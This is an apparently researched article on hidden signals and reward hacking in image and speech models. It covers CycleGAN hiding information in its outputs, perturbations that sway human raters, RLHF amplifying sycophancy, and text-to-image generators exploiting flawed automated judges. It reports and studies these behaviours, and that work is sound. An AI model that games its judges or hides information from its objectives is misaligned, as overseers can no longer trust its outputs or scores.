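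These maps should contain only a fixed set of colors, so the researchers tested for hidden information by replacing every pixel with the nearest permitted color, which removes faint variations, and reconstructing the frame from the cleaned map. The increase in error measures how much the reconstruction relied on hidden information. The error rose by 27.4 for ordinary CycleGAN and by 9.2 for a version trained with random noise added to the map before each reconstruction. The test would be harder to apply to photographs or paintings, which have no fixed set of colors.

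Noise during training makes a faint signal unreliable and so less useful to F. With the noise, the translations' average accuracy across object types rose only from 22.6% to 24.0%, while a system trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%.

Bashkirova and colleagues also found signs of a hidden signal when translating between two animated actors who performed the same actions against the same background. Each image had one correct counterpart, so the translator did not need to store extra information. The mismatch between photographs and maps makes a hidden signal necessary for an exact round trip, but a signal can apparently develop without such a mismatch.

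In medical images, the consequences are harder to spot. Pathologists stain tissue to make particular structures visible, and CycleGAN can translate an image of one stain into an imitation of another. In *Self Adversarial Attack as an Augmentation Method for Immunohistochemical Stainings*, Vasiljević, Feuerhake and colleagues (2021) translated kidney images from a stain that marks macrophages, a type of immune cell, to a general-purpose stain and back. The general stain does not specifically mark macrophages, but they reappeared after the round trip. When the researchers added noise to the intermediate image, the macrophages appeared in different but still plausible places. A reviewer who saw only the final image would have no obvious reason to doubt their positions.

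### An extra channel and a low-pass filter

Chu and colleagues proposed storing the extra information separately from the visible colors. A color image has three channels of pixel values, for red, green and blue. If the map had a fourth, F could store details of the photograph there, and training would put less pressure on it to alter the visible colors.

In *DSA-CycleGAN*, Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) tested this idea on kidney stains. They translated images from four stains into a fifth and measured how well an existing network could then find glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found, and equals 1 for a perfect result. For two stains similar to the target, the extra channel raised the average score from 0.852 to 0.867. For two very different stains, where the need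 for extra information is greatest, it lowered the average from 0.695 to 0.652. On images from an outside collection, the score fell from 0.877 to 0.778.

Nisar and colleagues suggest that some tissue features that belonged in the visible image had moved into the extra channel. The objective still did not specify which features should go in the image and which in the channel. All the methods they compared produced realistic images, so the differences became clear only when another network used those images. *CycleGAN for virtual stain transfer* (Vasiljević and colleagues, 2022) also warns that visual inspection can mislead, as can evaluation with a pretrained model.

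Another option is to remove the frequencies that carry the signal. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, used CycleGAN to make training data for a program that finds cell nuclei in microscope images. They drew masks of random ellipses to represent nuclei and had CycleGAN turn each mask into a realistic image. In a severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, but translating the image back recovered almost the whole mask. A program trained on such pairs would learn from labels for nuclei that are not in the picture.

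Their low-pass filter uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The filter sets the finest 50% to zero and converts the rest back into an image. During training, the second generator had to reconstruct the mask from this filtered image, while the discriminator still evaluated the unfiltered one. The nucleus-finding program had the following F1 scores on real images, in percent.

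| CycleGAN training | Varied images, looser match | Varied images, stricter match | Uniform images, looser match | Uniform images, stricter match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.6 | 43.3 | 92.1 | 77.3 |
| Low-pass filter | 74.0 | 67.4 | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 | 90.3 | 82.6 |
| Added noise | 50.3 | 44.5 | 79.1 | 61.1 |

The filter helped most when the program had to outline nuclei precisely. On the varied images with the looser standard, most of the gain came from fewer false detections. The share of detections that were correct rose from 74.3% to 94.0%, while the share of nuclei found fell slightly, from 63.7% to 61.1%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the results with added noise differed greatly between runs.

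With the filter, CycleGAN's images still differed from the original masks, but the reconstructed masks now matched the visible nuclei, so Utz and colleagues could use the reconstructed masks as labels. They saw no remaining hidden signal, but a filter of this kind would not remove a signal in coarser patterns. It also removes real detail, which matters little for the outline of a nucleus but would matter for dots on a roof.

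The methods so far still require an exact reconstruction. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (Wang and Lin, 2024) proposes relaxing that requirement. A zebra turned into a horse and back would need realistic stripes but not the original ones, so the horse image would not have to encode the original pattern.

### Unintended traces in newer image generators

Image generators that never make a round trip also leave invisible patterns. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an image's variation occurs at each frequency. In real photographs, the amount declines steadily towards the highest frequencies, which carry the finest detail, but it rises again at those frequencies in images from several types of generator, including the diffusion models behind many current systems.

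They trace the rise to nonlinear activations, the simple functions that neural networks apply between layers. A nonlinear function can create frequencies that its input lacked. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency:

cos²(kt) = ½ + ½ cos(2kt)

Repeating this over many layers pushes energy towards the finest detail. When Li and colleagues removed the activations from one image decoder, the rise almost disappeared, and it was much weaker in a network with random, untrained weights. This trace is a by-product of how the networks compute and, unlike CycleGAN's signal, is not known to carry a message about a source image. In practice, it helps identify machine-made pictures.

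Such traces can be as fragile as the one in the maps. In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), JPEG compression, resizing and added noise erased the high-frequency traces left by a component of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. These operations also leave their own high-frequency marks, and one detector in the study had learned to classify images entirely by the marks from JPEG compression.

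## Small image changes that shift human judgments

Human vision might respond to a pattern that the viewer dismisses as noise or never notices, so the signal hidden in one of CycleGAN's maps could affect which map people prefer even though they cannot see it. If such a pattern made raters even slightly more likely to choose a map, its score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula would no longer be zero. Training would then reward the pattern, and the raters could not explain why they had voted for it.

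Researchers have used adversarial perturbations, small image changes calculated to make a neural network give a chosen answer, to test whether such changes also shift human judgments. Because each perturbation targets a known answer, researchers can check whether one that makes networks label an image "cat" also makes people more likely to choose "cat".

### How researchers limit the change

An image classifier is a network that takes an image's pixel values, each between 0 and 255, and gives a probability for each of its categories. To push a picture toward "cat", a program calculates whether raising or lowering each value would increase the probability of "cat". It moves every value a small step in that direction, then repeats the process.

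A limit called epsilon (ε) keeps the result close to the original. If xᵢ is a value in the original image and x′ᵢ is the same value afterward, then

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

With ε = 2, a pixel value of 120 must stay between 118 and 122. Changes this small can make a network confidently misclassify a picture, because many thousands of them all push its answer the same way.

Nobody can run this calculation on a person's visual system. But a perturbation designed for one network often fools others with a different structure or training data, and one designed for several networks at once does so even more often. Researchers therefore design perturbations for a group of networks and then test them on people.

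### Images shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) generated image perturbations using ten networks, with an added layer that imitated how the eye blurs whatever is away from the center of view. In the experiment, 38 people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two answers (dog or cat, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). The perturbations had an ε of 32. They were noticeable, but the researchers judged them too small to change what an unhurried viewer would call the picture.

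Any added noise can make a briefly shown picture harder to recognize, so Elsayed and colleagues measured the effect of the particular pattern by comparing each perturbed image with a version that had the perturbation upside down. The flipped noise was equally strong but no longer lined up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most participants were less accurate with the upright perturbation: 22 of 35 for pets, 23 of 32 for vegetables and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes. The average difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

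In another test, neither answer was right. A participant might see an airplane that the researchers had altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". People picked the targeted answer more than half the time in all three groups. Poor image quality alone would not explain this, since a blurry airplane looks no more like a dog than like a cat. The perturbations in this test were slightly larger, with an ε of 40.

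These results apply to people who have very little time to judge an image. Elsayed and colleagues found that their images generally did not fool viewers who had unlimited time, and professional image raters have at least a few seconds per image.

### Paired choices with no time limit

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, addressed the time limit directly. Their first experiment is the 2018 one, with the same 38 people, so it is not independent evidence. They estimate that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control (95% confidence interval), and they point out several weaknesses in the design.

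The perturbation size, ε = 32, is larger than researchers usually use against networks. A forced choice between "dog" and "cat" also cannot show whether a perturbed dog looked like a cat or just like a less clear dog, although the airplane test partly answers this. The perturbation might also have covered an important part of the picture that the upside-down version would have left visible. When 50 other people classified the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that covered detail may explain part of the original effect.

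In their three new experiments, participants instead saw two copies of the same picture side by side, each with a different perturbation, and both stayed on screen until they chose one. Every question took the form "Which image looks more cat-like?" Since both copies showed the same scene, the visible content could not decide the answer. The researchers used four perturbation sizes (ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16), and each person made 96 choices, plus eight easy ones to check attention.

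| Experiment | People | Example of the two versions | Choices above 50% for the version networks favored (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 389 | A cat pushed toward "cat", and the same cat pushed away from it | 3 to 5 points |
| Third | 396 | An omelet pushed toward "cat", and the same omelet with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| Fourth | 389 | An omelet pushed toward "cat", and the same omelet pushed toward "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

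Each experiment has a weakness that another helps to address. In the second, the perturbation might make a cat more cat-like by sharpening the picture. The third controls for the strength of the noise, but a perturbation that lines up with the picture may be easier to notice than its mirror image. A follow-up confirmed that people saw the targeted version as more distorted, but showed that they did not base their choices on distortion. In the fourth, participants gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they can't just have been picking the cleaner image. But it isn't clear exactly what it means for an omelet to look like a cat, and participants may have interpreted the question differently.

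The bias grew with the perturbation size, ε, and varied between categories, but it was above chance for all four categories or pairs of categories in each experiment. Even ε = 2 had a reliable effect. At that size, people in the fourth experiment chose the version that matched the question 52% of the time. A network that was not used to design the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time, so people are far less sensitive to them than machines are.

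Participants do not seem to have known that anything was influencing them. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Asking raters whether a faint pattern affected them would therefore be a poor way to find out.

People and networks may respond to some of the same features. In a further experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighboring patches, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate any part of an image to any other. People more often chose the self-attention perturbations as the better match for the target category. Those perturbations contained more edges, often aligned with edges already in the picture, and people tended to prefer whichever perturbation had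 stronger edges. This correlation was weak, at 0.16, so edges explain only a little of people's choices.

### From one choice to thousands of ratings

Suppose raters choose the perturbed version of an image over an otherwise identical version 55% of the time. The perturbation then has very little effect on any single choice, adding about five votes per 100 to the 50 expected by chance. The effect would be hard to detect even in one person's complete results. Someone with a true rate of 55% who made 96 choices would have roughly a one in five chance of picking the perturbed version no more than half the time.

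Over 10,000 choices, the same bias produces about 5,500 votes for the perturbed version. Without bias, the expected number would be 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the surplus is ten standard deviations. Adding raters who share the bias makes the surplus more certain. Veerabadran and colleagues found that some images affected separate groups of participants in the same way, and warn that an effect too weak to matter for an individual can be reliable across a population. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar process for biases that come from the conditions in which people rate. If raters share such a bias and it survives training, the model may acquire it.

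A reward model fitted to these votes would score the perturbed version higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Inattention reduces this gap without removing it. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, the perturbed version's share of the votes falls from 55% to 54.5%, and the gap shrinks to 0.18.

The next stage of training can make a small gap matter more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this for chatbots that learn to agree with their users' false beliefs. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each output y by a factor that depends on its score r(y):

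new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

β measures how much weight training gives to high scores relative to keeping the model close to its starting point. If a model starts out producing the plain and perturbed versions equally often, and raters choose the perturbed one in a fraction p of comparisons, the trained model's odds of producing the perturbed version are (p/(1 − p))^β. The table shows how often the model would produce it for some illustrative values of β.

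| Raters' choices for the perturbed version | Score gap | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 57% | 0.28 | 57% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' bias exactly, but stronger training turns a very slight preference among raters into the model's usual behavior.

This calculation generously assumes that the model already produces the pattern half the time. If only one image in 1,000 contained it at first, a 55% preference and β = 10 would raise the rate to about 7 in 1,000. It also assumes that the model produces such patterns at all. The experimenters calculated their perturbations to target a particular category, and an image generator might never produce anything like them by accident.

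The calculation also assumes that the pattern is the only difference between the images, but raters usually compare images that differ in obvious ways. If the effects added together, an image that would win 73% of votes on its visible merits would win about 77% with the pattern. But the pattern might have no influence when raters can see other differences. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, people made few errors when classifying single perturbed images, even with ε = 16.

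What raters judge also matters. The participants judged resemblance to an animal or object, whereas raters of generated images are more likely to judge quality or how well a picture fits a request. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open, for instance, whether a perturbation could make a face look more trustworthy.

These experiments measured bias in people's choices, but none trained a model on the biased ratings. Shapira and colleagues studied agreement in text and found that reward gaps changed behavior in every configuration they tested. For images, the effect of this bias on a trained generator is still an inference.

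In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits, such as a shape that could be a 3 or a 7, and collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people. Training classifiers on these judgments made them about 20 percentage points better at predicting people's answers, and adjusting them to one person added about another five. The researchers then used two people's classifiers to generate digits that those two people would read differently, which worked better than a random baseline. The system had thus learned from human judgments how to influence them. But people could easily see that the digits were ambiguous, and the classifiers were trained to predict answers, not to produce images that people rate highly.

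### Much stronger effects from robust networks

The perturbations described so far came from ordinary classifiers. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, meaning they were trained on perturbed images so that small changes would fool them less easily. To change such a network's answer, a perturbation has to alter features the network relies on more firmly, and people turned out to rely on those features too.

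The study's 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no patterns flashed afterward, and chose among nine animal categories. At a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers designed the perturbations to suggest a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had very little effect. The results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so very brief viewing does not explain them.

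A budget of 30 sounds slightly smaller than the ε of 32 from 2018, but the two numbers measure different things. Epsilon limits each value separately. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total distance between the images, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

distance = √( sum over all i of (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Their images had 150,528 values, so the largest possible distance, from solid black to solid white, was about 388. A budget of 30 is 7.7% of that, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The change can be uneven, so a program could switch 900 values from 0 to 1, the full range, and leave the rest alone, because √900 = 30. This would not be possible with an ε of 16, because no value could change by more than 16 levels. If every value in one of these images changed by the full 16 levels, the distance would be about 24.

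Size therefore explains only part of the difference between a 90% change in answers and a bias of a few points. The type of network also matters a lot, since the ordinary network produced weak results. The tasks differed too, with one group naming a single image and the other choosing between near-identical copies.

The stronger result is also less relevant to hidden influence than it first seems. Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as the limit because random noise of that size does not change what people think a picture shows. A change within that limit is numerically small but can still be visible. Elsayed and colleagues had asked whether their own images fooled viewers or changed what the pictures really showed. If most people now see a dog, the picture has arguably become a picture of a dog. A rater can judge a visible dog, whereas the participants who chose between two omelets did not know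 what they were responding to.

### How much depends on the test

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue that experiments of this kind can easily exaggerate how much people agree with networks. They mainly criticize Zhou and Firestone's 2019 study of "fooling images", which are mostly abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In two of that study's experiments, participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, and Zhou and Firestone counted about 90% of participants as agreeing with the network at above-chance rates.

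Dujmović and colleagues point out that a participant needed only two matches in 48 to count as agreeing with the network. By the same method, about 45% of people guessing without seeing the images would appear to agree. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of images, still well above the chance rate of 2%, so they ran further experiments to find out where the agreement came from.

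One image contains a glowing orange curve, which the network labels a volcano. "Volcano" is a sensible guess if the other options have nothing to do with orange curves, but much less obvious if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Over ten images with four options each, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% when they also fitted the picture, against 25% by chance. Agreement also depended heavily on which image the researchers chose to represent a category, and for some static-like images it was no better than chance.

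These findings are a good reason to doubt that networks and people recognize objects in the same way. They are a weaker objection to the concern about ratings, because a rater's vote affects a reward model whether it comes from deep similarities in vision or a vague impression of fur. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the brief-exposure effect is real but small. Their results do suggest that the bias of 3 to 7 points depends on the particular images and questions used, and that another rating task could produce a very different figure.

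In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to make human faces look like monkey faces and the reverse. They showed people each image for 1.5 seconds, with no deadline for answering. Perturbations designed for a group of ordinary networks were "essentially ineffective", even when the noise was easy to see. Some other methods did shift people's answers, including blending one face into another and translating faces with CycleGAN. The failure of the network-based perturbations fits with the few errors that Veerabadran and colleagues found for single images, and in both cases participants could answer from what they plainly saw.

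Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust classifiers categorize pictures as people do. They took four such classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of them confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched each person's choices at least 85% of the time, which suggests that the pictures did mean something to people.

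The four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be close to 50%, because whenever a person agreed with one classifier in a pair, they disagreed with the other. Surprisingly, none of the four did noticeably better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues showed in a simulation that a classifier with the same preferences as people would have scored about 86%. They also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures, so this constraint did not apply to them. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

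This is compatible with the strong effects that Gaziv and colleagues found, because a classifier can respond to some of the same features as people and still divide pictures into categories differently. Adversarial training controls a classifier's response only to small changes around ordinary photographs. It does not directly determine where the boundaries between categories lie beyond those changes, and the generated pictures did not have to stay close to any photograph. Gaziv and colleagues also used much larger changes than their network was trained on, with a budget of 30 compared with 3 in training, so nothing guaranteed that people would respond as they did. Among the 17 additional classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that those with better robustness scores agreed more with people.

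## Image generators scored by automated judges

Training an image generator takes far more ratings than people can supply, so developers have software score most or all of the images. Some of these automated judges are reward models fitted to human votes, and others use no votes. These judges can miss faults that are obvious to a person, and training can then lead the generator to produce images with those faults.

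### How scores train an image generator

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. If r(x, c) is the judge's score for image x and prompt c, reinforcement learning adjusts the model to maximize

average of r(x, c) − λ × KL

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives this as the general form of the objective. KL measures how far the model's images have drifted from those of the original model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A small λ has the same effect as a large β in the earlier formula for how training amplifies a preference.

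Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, explain a common way to do this. The model makes a group of images for the same prompt (16 in their experiments), and the training program compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage of image i = (score of i − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four images score 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34. The average is 0.31 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so the best image has an advantage of 1.34. Scores of 0.307, 0.309, 0.311 and 0.313 would give the same advantages, although the gaps are ten times smaller. So when the images in a group are otherwise alike, a tiny quirk of the judge can influence training as much as a real difference in quality. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026),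 a survey of these methods, describes one such quirk. Some methods add random noise while generating an image, and reward models can misclassify the leftover grain as fine texture and score it higher.

Most automated judges score either an image's appearance or how well it matches the prompt. Developers typically score appearance with a model that predicts which pictures people like. To score the match, they may use an object detector, which checks for the things the prompt mentions, or a vision-language model, which can answer questions about the image.

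### High scores for visibly flawed images

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several of these scores to see how each would affect its images. They used HPS, which predicts human preference; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge an image's match to the prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

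Each reward mostly improved the qualities it measured and often worsened others. HPS led to vivid, over-saturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and training began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes built around the requested objects, which scored lower for appearance. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier results, but the colors were still unnatural.

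Under every reward, the generator also made pictures with broken structure, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a system gets high scores while doing badly at what the scores are supposed to measure. A reviewer could see these faults without the contrast enhancement needed to see the signal in CycleGAN's maps.

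To test the judges directly, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were generated from the same prompt, but human annotators had marked one as free of such faults and the other as flawed. The table shows how often each judge scored the clean image higher.

| Judge | What it scores | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
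| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | Image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Grounding DINO | Requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | Match to the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and match | 86 | 92 | 24 |

The judges failed in different ways. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score. An object detector can still detect a chair with a misshapen leg, so training will keep a change that makes objects easier to detect even if it also distorts them. HPS did little better than chance. MANIQA scored the flawed image higher in 122 pairs, about three standard deviations more than chance would produce, so training on it could encourage flaws.

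The evidence that training made the pictures worse overall is mixed. Hong and colleagues also used a benchmark called WISE, in which the vision-language model GPT-4o scores realism. For the small version of Janus-Pro, every reward raised the realism score above the untrained model's. For the larger version, HPS and Grounding DINO lowered the score, while ORM and the combined reward raised it slightly.

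### Adding an artifact detector

The researchers then built a judge specifically for visible faults, called ArtifactReward. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, and asked it whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability it gives to "no", as a share of the probabilities for "yes" and "no":

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

A program improved the question without changing the model. It tried the question on about 200 labeled images, collected the mistakes, and generated new wordings to address them. It then kept the wordings that worked best and repeated the process. One resulting prompt directs the model to look for irregular lighting, odd placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. Of the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 and the flawed image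 higher in 39, and tied on two.

Adding this score to the existing rewards raised WISE's measure of realism in every case.

| Reward used in training | Small model, without detector | Small model, with detector | Large model, without detector | Large model, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
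| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

With HPS, the small model's aesthetics score fell from 0.612 to 0.547, which Hong and colleagues consider a reasonable trade-off for less exaggerated color. On a second benchmark, the detector also improved the small model's overall score under every reward, but only by about 0.01 to 0.02 on scores just under 1.

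Both benchmarks use AI models as judges. Example pictures support the results, but the evidence for greater realism comes largely from one automated judge scoring a generator whose training was guided by another. Confidence in that gain should depend on what such judges can detect in an image.

### Errors that vision-language judges miss

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested this by inserting known errors into good outputs. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to generate a picture for each of 750 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote an instruction for adding a particular error, such as turning a red car blue or making a shadow point toward the light, and the image model edited the picture. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write correct answers to 600 questions about existing images and then altered versions, for example by adding a statue to the description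 of a park.

Human annotators compared each altered output with its original. They kept changes that were subtle but should lower the score, and separately labeled changes that should not affect it. This left 1,844 images and 1,253 answers with real errors, plus 992 harmless changes as controls. Because the annotators saw both versions and a description of the intended change, the study shows that people can confirm these errors, but doesn't show whether a hurried rater would find them unaided.

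Four vision-language models then acted as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. Depending on the test, they scored a single output, chose the better of two, or scored an output with a correct version as a reference. The instructions were either plain or listed criteria such as accuracy and completeness. The ranges below cover the four judges.

| Method | Image errors missed | Answer errors missed | Harmless image changes that made no difference |
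|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain instructions | 46–55% | 32–44% | 55–68% |
| Single score, listed criteria | 33–47% | 25–33% | 43–60% |
| Single score with a reference | 22–30% | 15–22% | 30–36% |
| Paired comparison, plain instructions | 32–36% | 13–23% | 20–35% |
| Paired comparison, listed criteria | 18–26% | 12–16% | 11–19% |

When automated judges had plain instructions and gave a single score, that score stayed the same for about half of the flawed images. Violations of physics and common sense, such as ice that should have melted, were the hardest errors to detect, and clashes of style or setting were the easiest.

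Paired comparison with listed criteria missed the fewest errors, but the last column weakens that result. When the change was harmless, the judges rated the two images equal less than a fifth of the time. A judge that nearly always picks a winner will catch more real errors but also invent differences. The editing process may also have made the errors easier to catch, if it left small defects that made the original look better. Invented differences matter in training because the advantage formula can turn a small gap into a large update.

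More reasoning did not reliably help the judges. For single scores on images, a medium amount worked better than a high amount, and more reasoning generally made paired comparisons worse. Sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its written explanation but did not change its score. Counting those explanations as detections improved the results only slightly.

### How far the best models' perception has come

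Newer models interpret images much better than the low scores on older tests suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question requires counting the mugs at the front of a group of coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

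The researchers wrote the questions in families of four close variants. They started each family from a question that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had got wrong at least once in four tries. The questions therefore overrepresent the kinds of task that models find hard, which makes the high scores more impressive.

The same five models were less consistent, solving an average of 85.8% of the families when they had to get every variant right across repeated tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, cites the technical report's finding that 31% of wrong answers involved position, direction or a path through the image, and 23% involved miscounting.

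These scores probably overstate how well the same models would judge images. The question about the mugs directs the model to the steam, but a judge scoring a picture must find any errors itself. This could be one reason listing criteria helped the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues. Those judges were earlier models, so current ones may miss fewer errors.

A judge with a low error rate can still distort training. If a judge misjudged 3% of images at random, about 39% of groups of 16 would contain at least one mistake, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over many groups. But a judge that consistently overrates images with a particular flaw gives them a high advantage every time they appear, so the generator makes more of them. The judge's error rate then rises during training, even though the judge has not changed.

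### Combining and retraining judges

Developers can respond by adding judges that assess different qualities. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, began with a reward model trained on about five million human votes. When they trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the score kept rising while actual image quality leveled off and then fell, so even a very large number of votes did not prevent reward hacking. Stopping training early avoids the worst of the damage, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not remove the cause.

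Ban and colleagues added a vision-language judge that answers a checklist of questions for each prompt about what the image should contain and, when the user wants a literal result, what it should leave out. They also wrote detectors for faults that had appeared in training, including garbled text and a drift toward photorealism in images meant to look like cartoons. To detect the drift, the judge compares the new image with one from the original generator.

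The detectors work as vetoes. If one finds a fault, the program cancels any positive preference score for that image, but an image without the fault earns no bonus. If z is the preference score relative to other images, and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, then

score used in training = z − v × max(z, 0)

A bonus would give the generator another score to exploit. The veto avoids that, but the generator can still benefit from faults that the detector misses.

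People compared images without knowing which model had made them, and their choices put the trained FLUX.2-dev 69 Elo points above the original, which means it would win about 60% of direct comparisons. For Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, the gain was about 20 points, or roughly 53% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 13 points on the trained model's rating. This is better evidence than an automated benchmark because people judged the images.

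The detectors cover only faults that someone has already noticed, just as researchers added the white lines in the robot-hand experiment only after seeing the trick. By Mahran's condition, an extra judge helps only if it can tell apart images that the other judges cannot. In this system, the same vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answers the checklists and runs the detectors, and it was also the starting point for the preference model. Using models from different developers might not be enough, because they may share weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, reports consistent weaknesses in the models it evaluated.

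The other option is to retrain the judge as the generator changes. Mao and colleagues compare the average score of generated images with the average score of a set of good reference images. If the generated images score higher, they take this as a sign of reward hacking and train the judge to tell the two sets apart, as a discriminator does in CycleGAN. In one comparison, people preferred the resulting images over those from a fixed-judge method 70% of the time.

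Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original judge's bias remains. The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, which produced eight for each prompt. If Qwen-Image often makes a particular mistake, training does not teach the judge to penalize that mistake, because it also appears in the images used as good examples.

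## Speech whose tone and voice a transcript leaves out

Software that judges speech often works from a transcript, which leaves out some of what a listener would hear. This became a practical problem with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Earlier voice assistants usually turned speech into text, wrote a reply and read it aloud. GPT-4o uses a single neural network to take in and produce sound, so its replies can vary in voice and tone as well as in words. OpenAI's safety report on the model, *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), describes rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the voice of the person it was talking to. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's, a change that a transcript would not show.

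### What a transcript drops

OpenAI had a good reason to use transcripts, because it already had written safety tests and programs that scored written answers. To reuse them, it had a text-to-speech program read the prompts to GPT-4o and then scored the text of the spoken replies, judging the sound only in tests that were about sound. On the text scores, GPT-4o avoided unsafe content about as reliably in speech as in writing, with scores of 1.0 and 0.99. This is good evidence that its refusals carried over to speech, but not about how the replies sounded. OpenAI acknowledged that text does not capture background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice, and that synthetic prompts may lack the intonation, noise and overlapping talk of real conversations.

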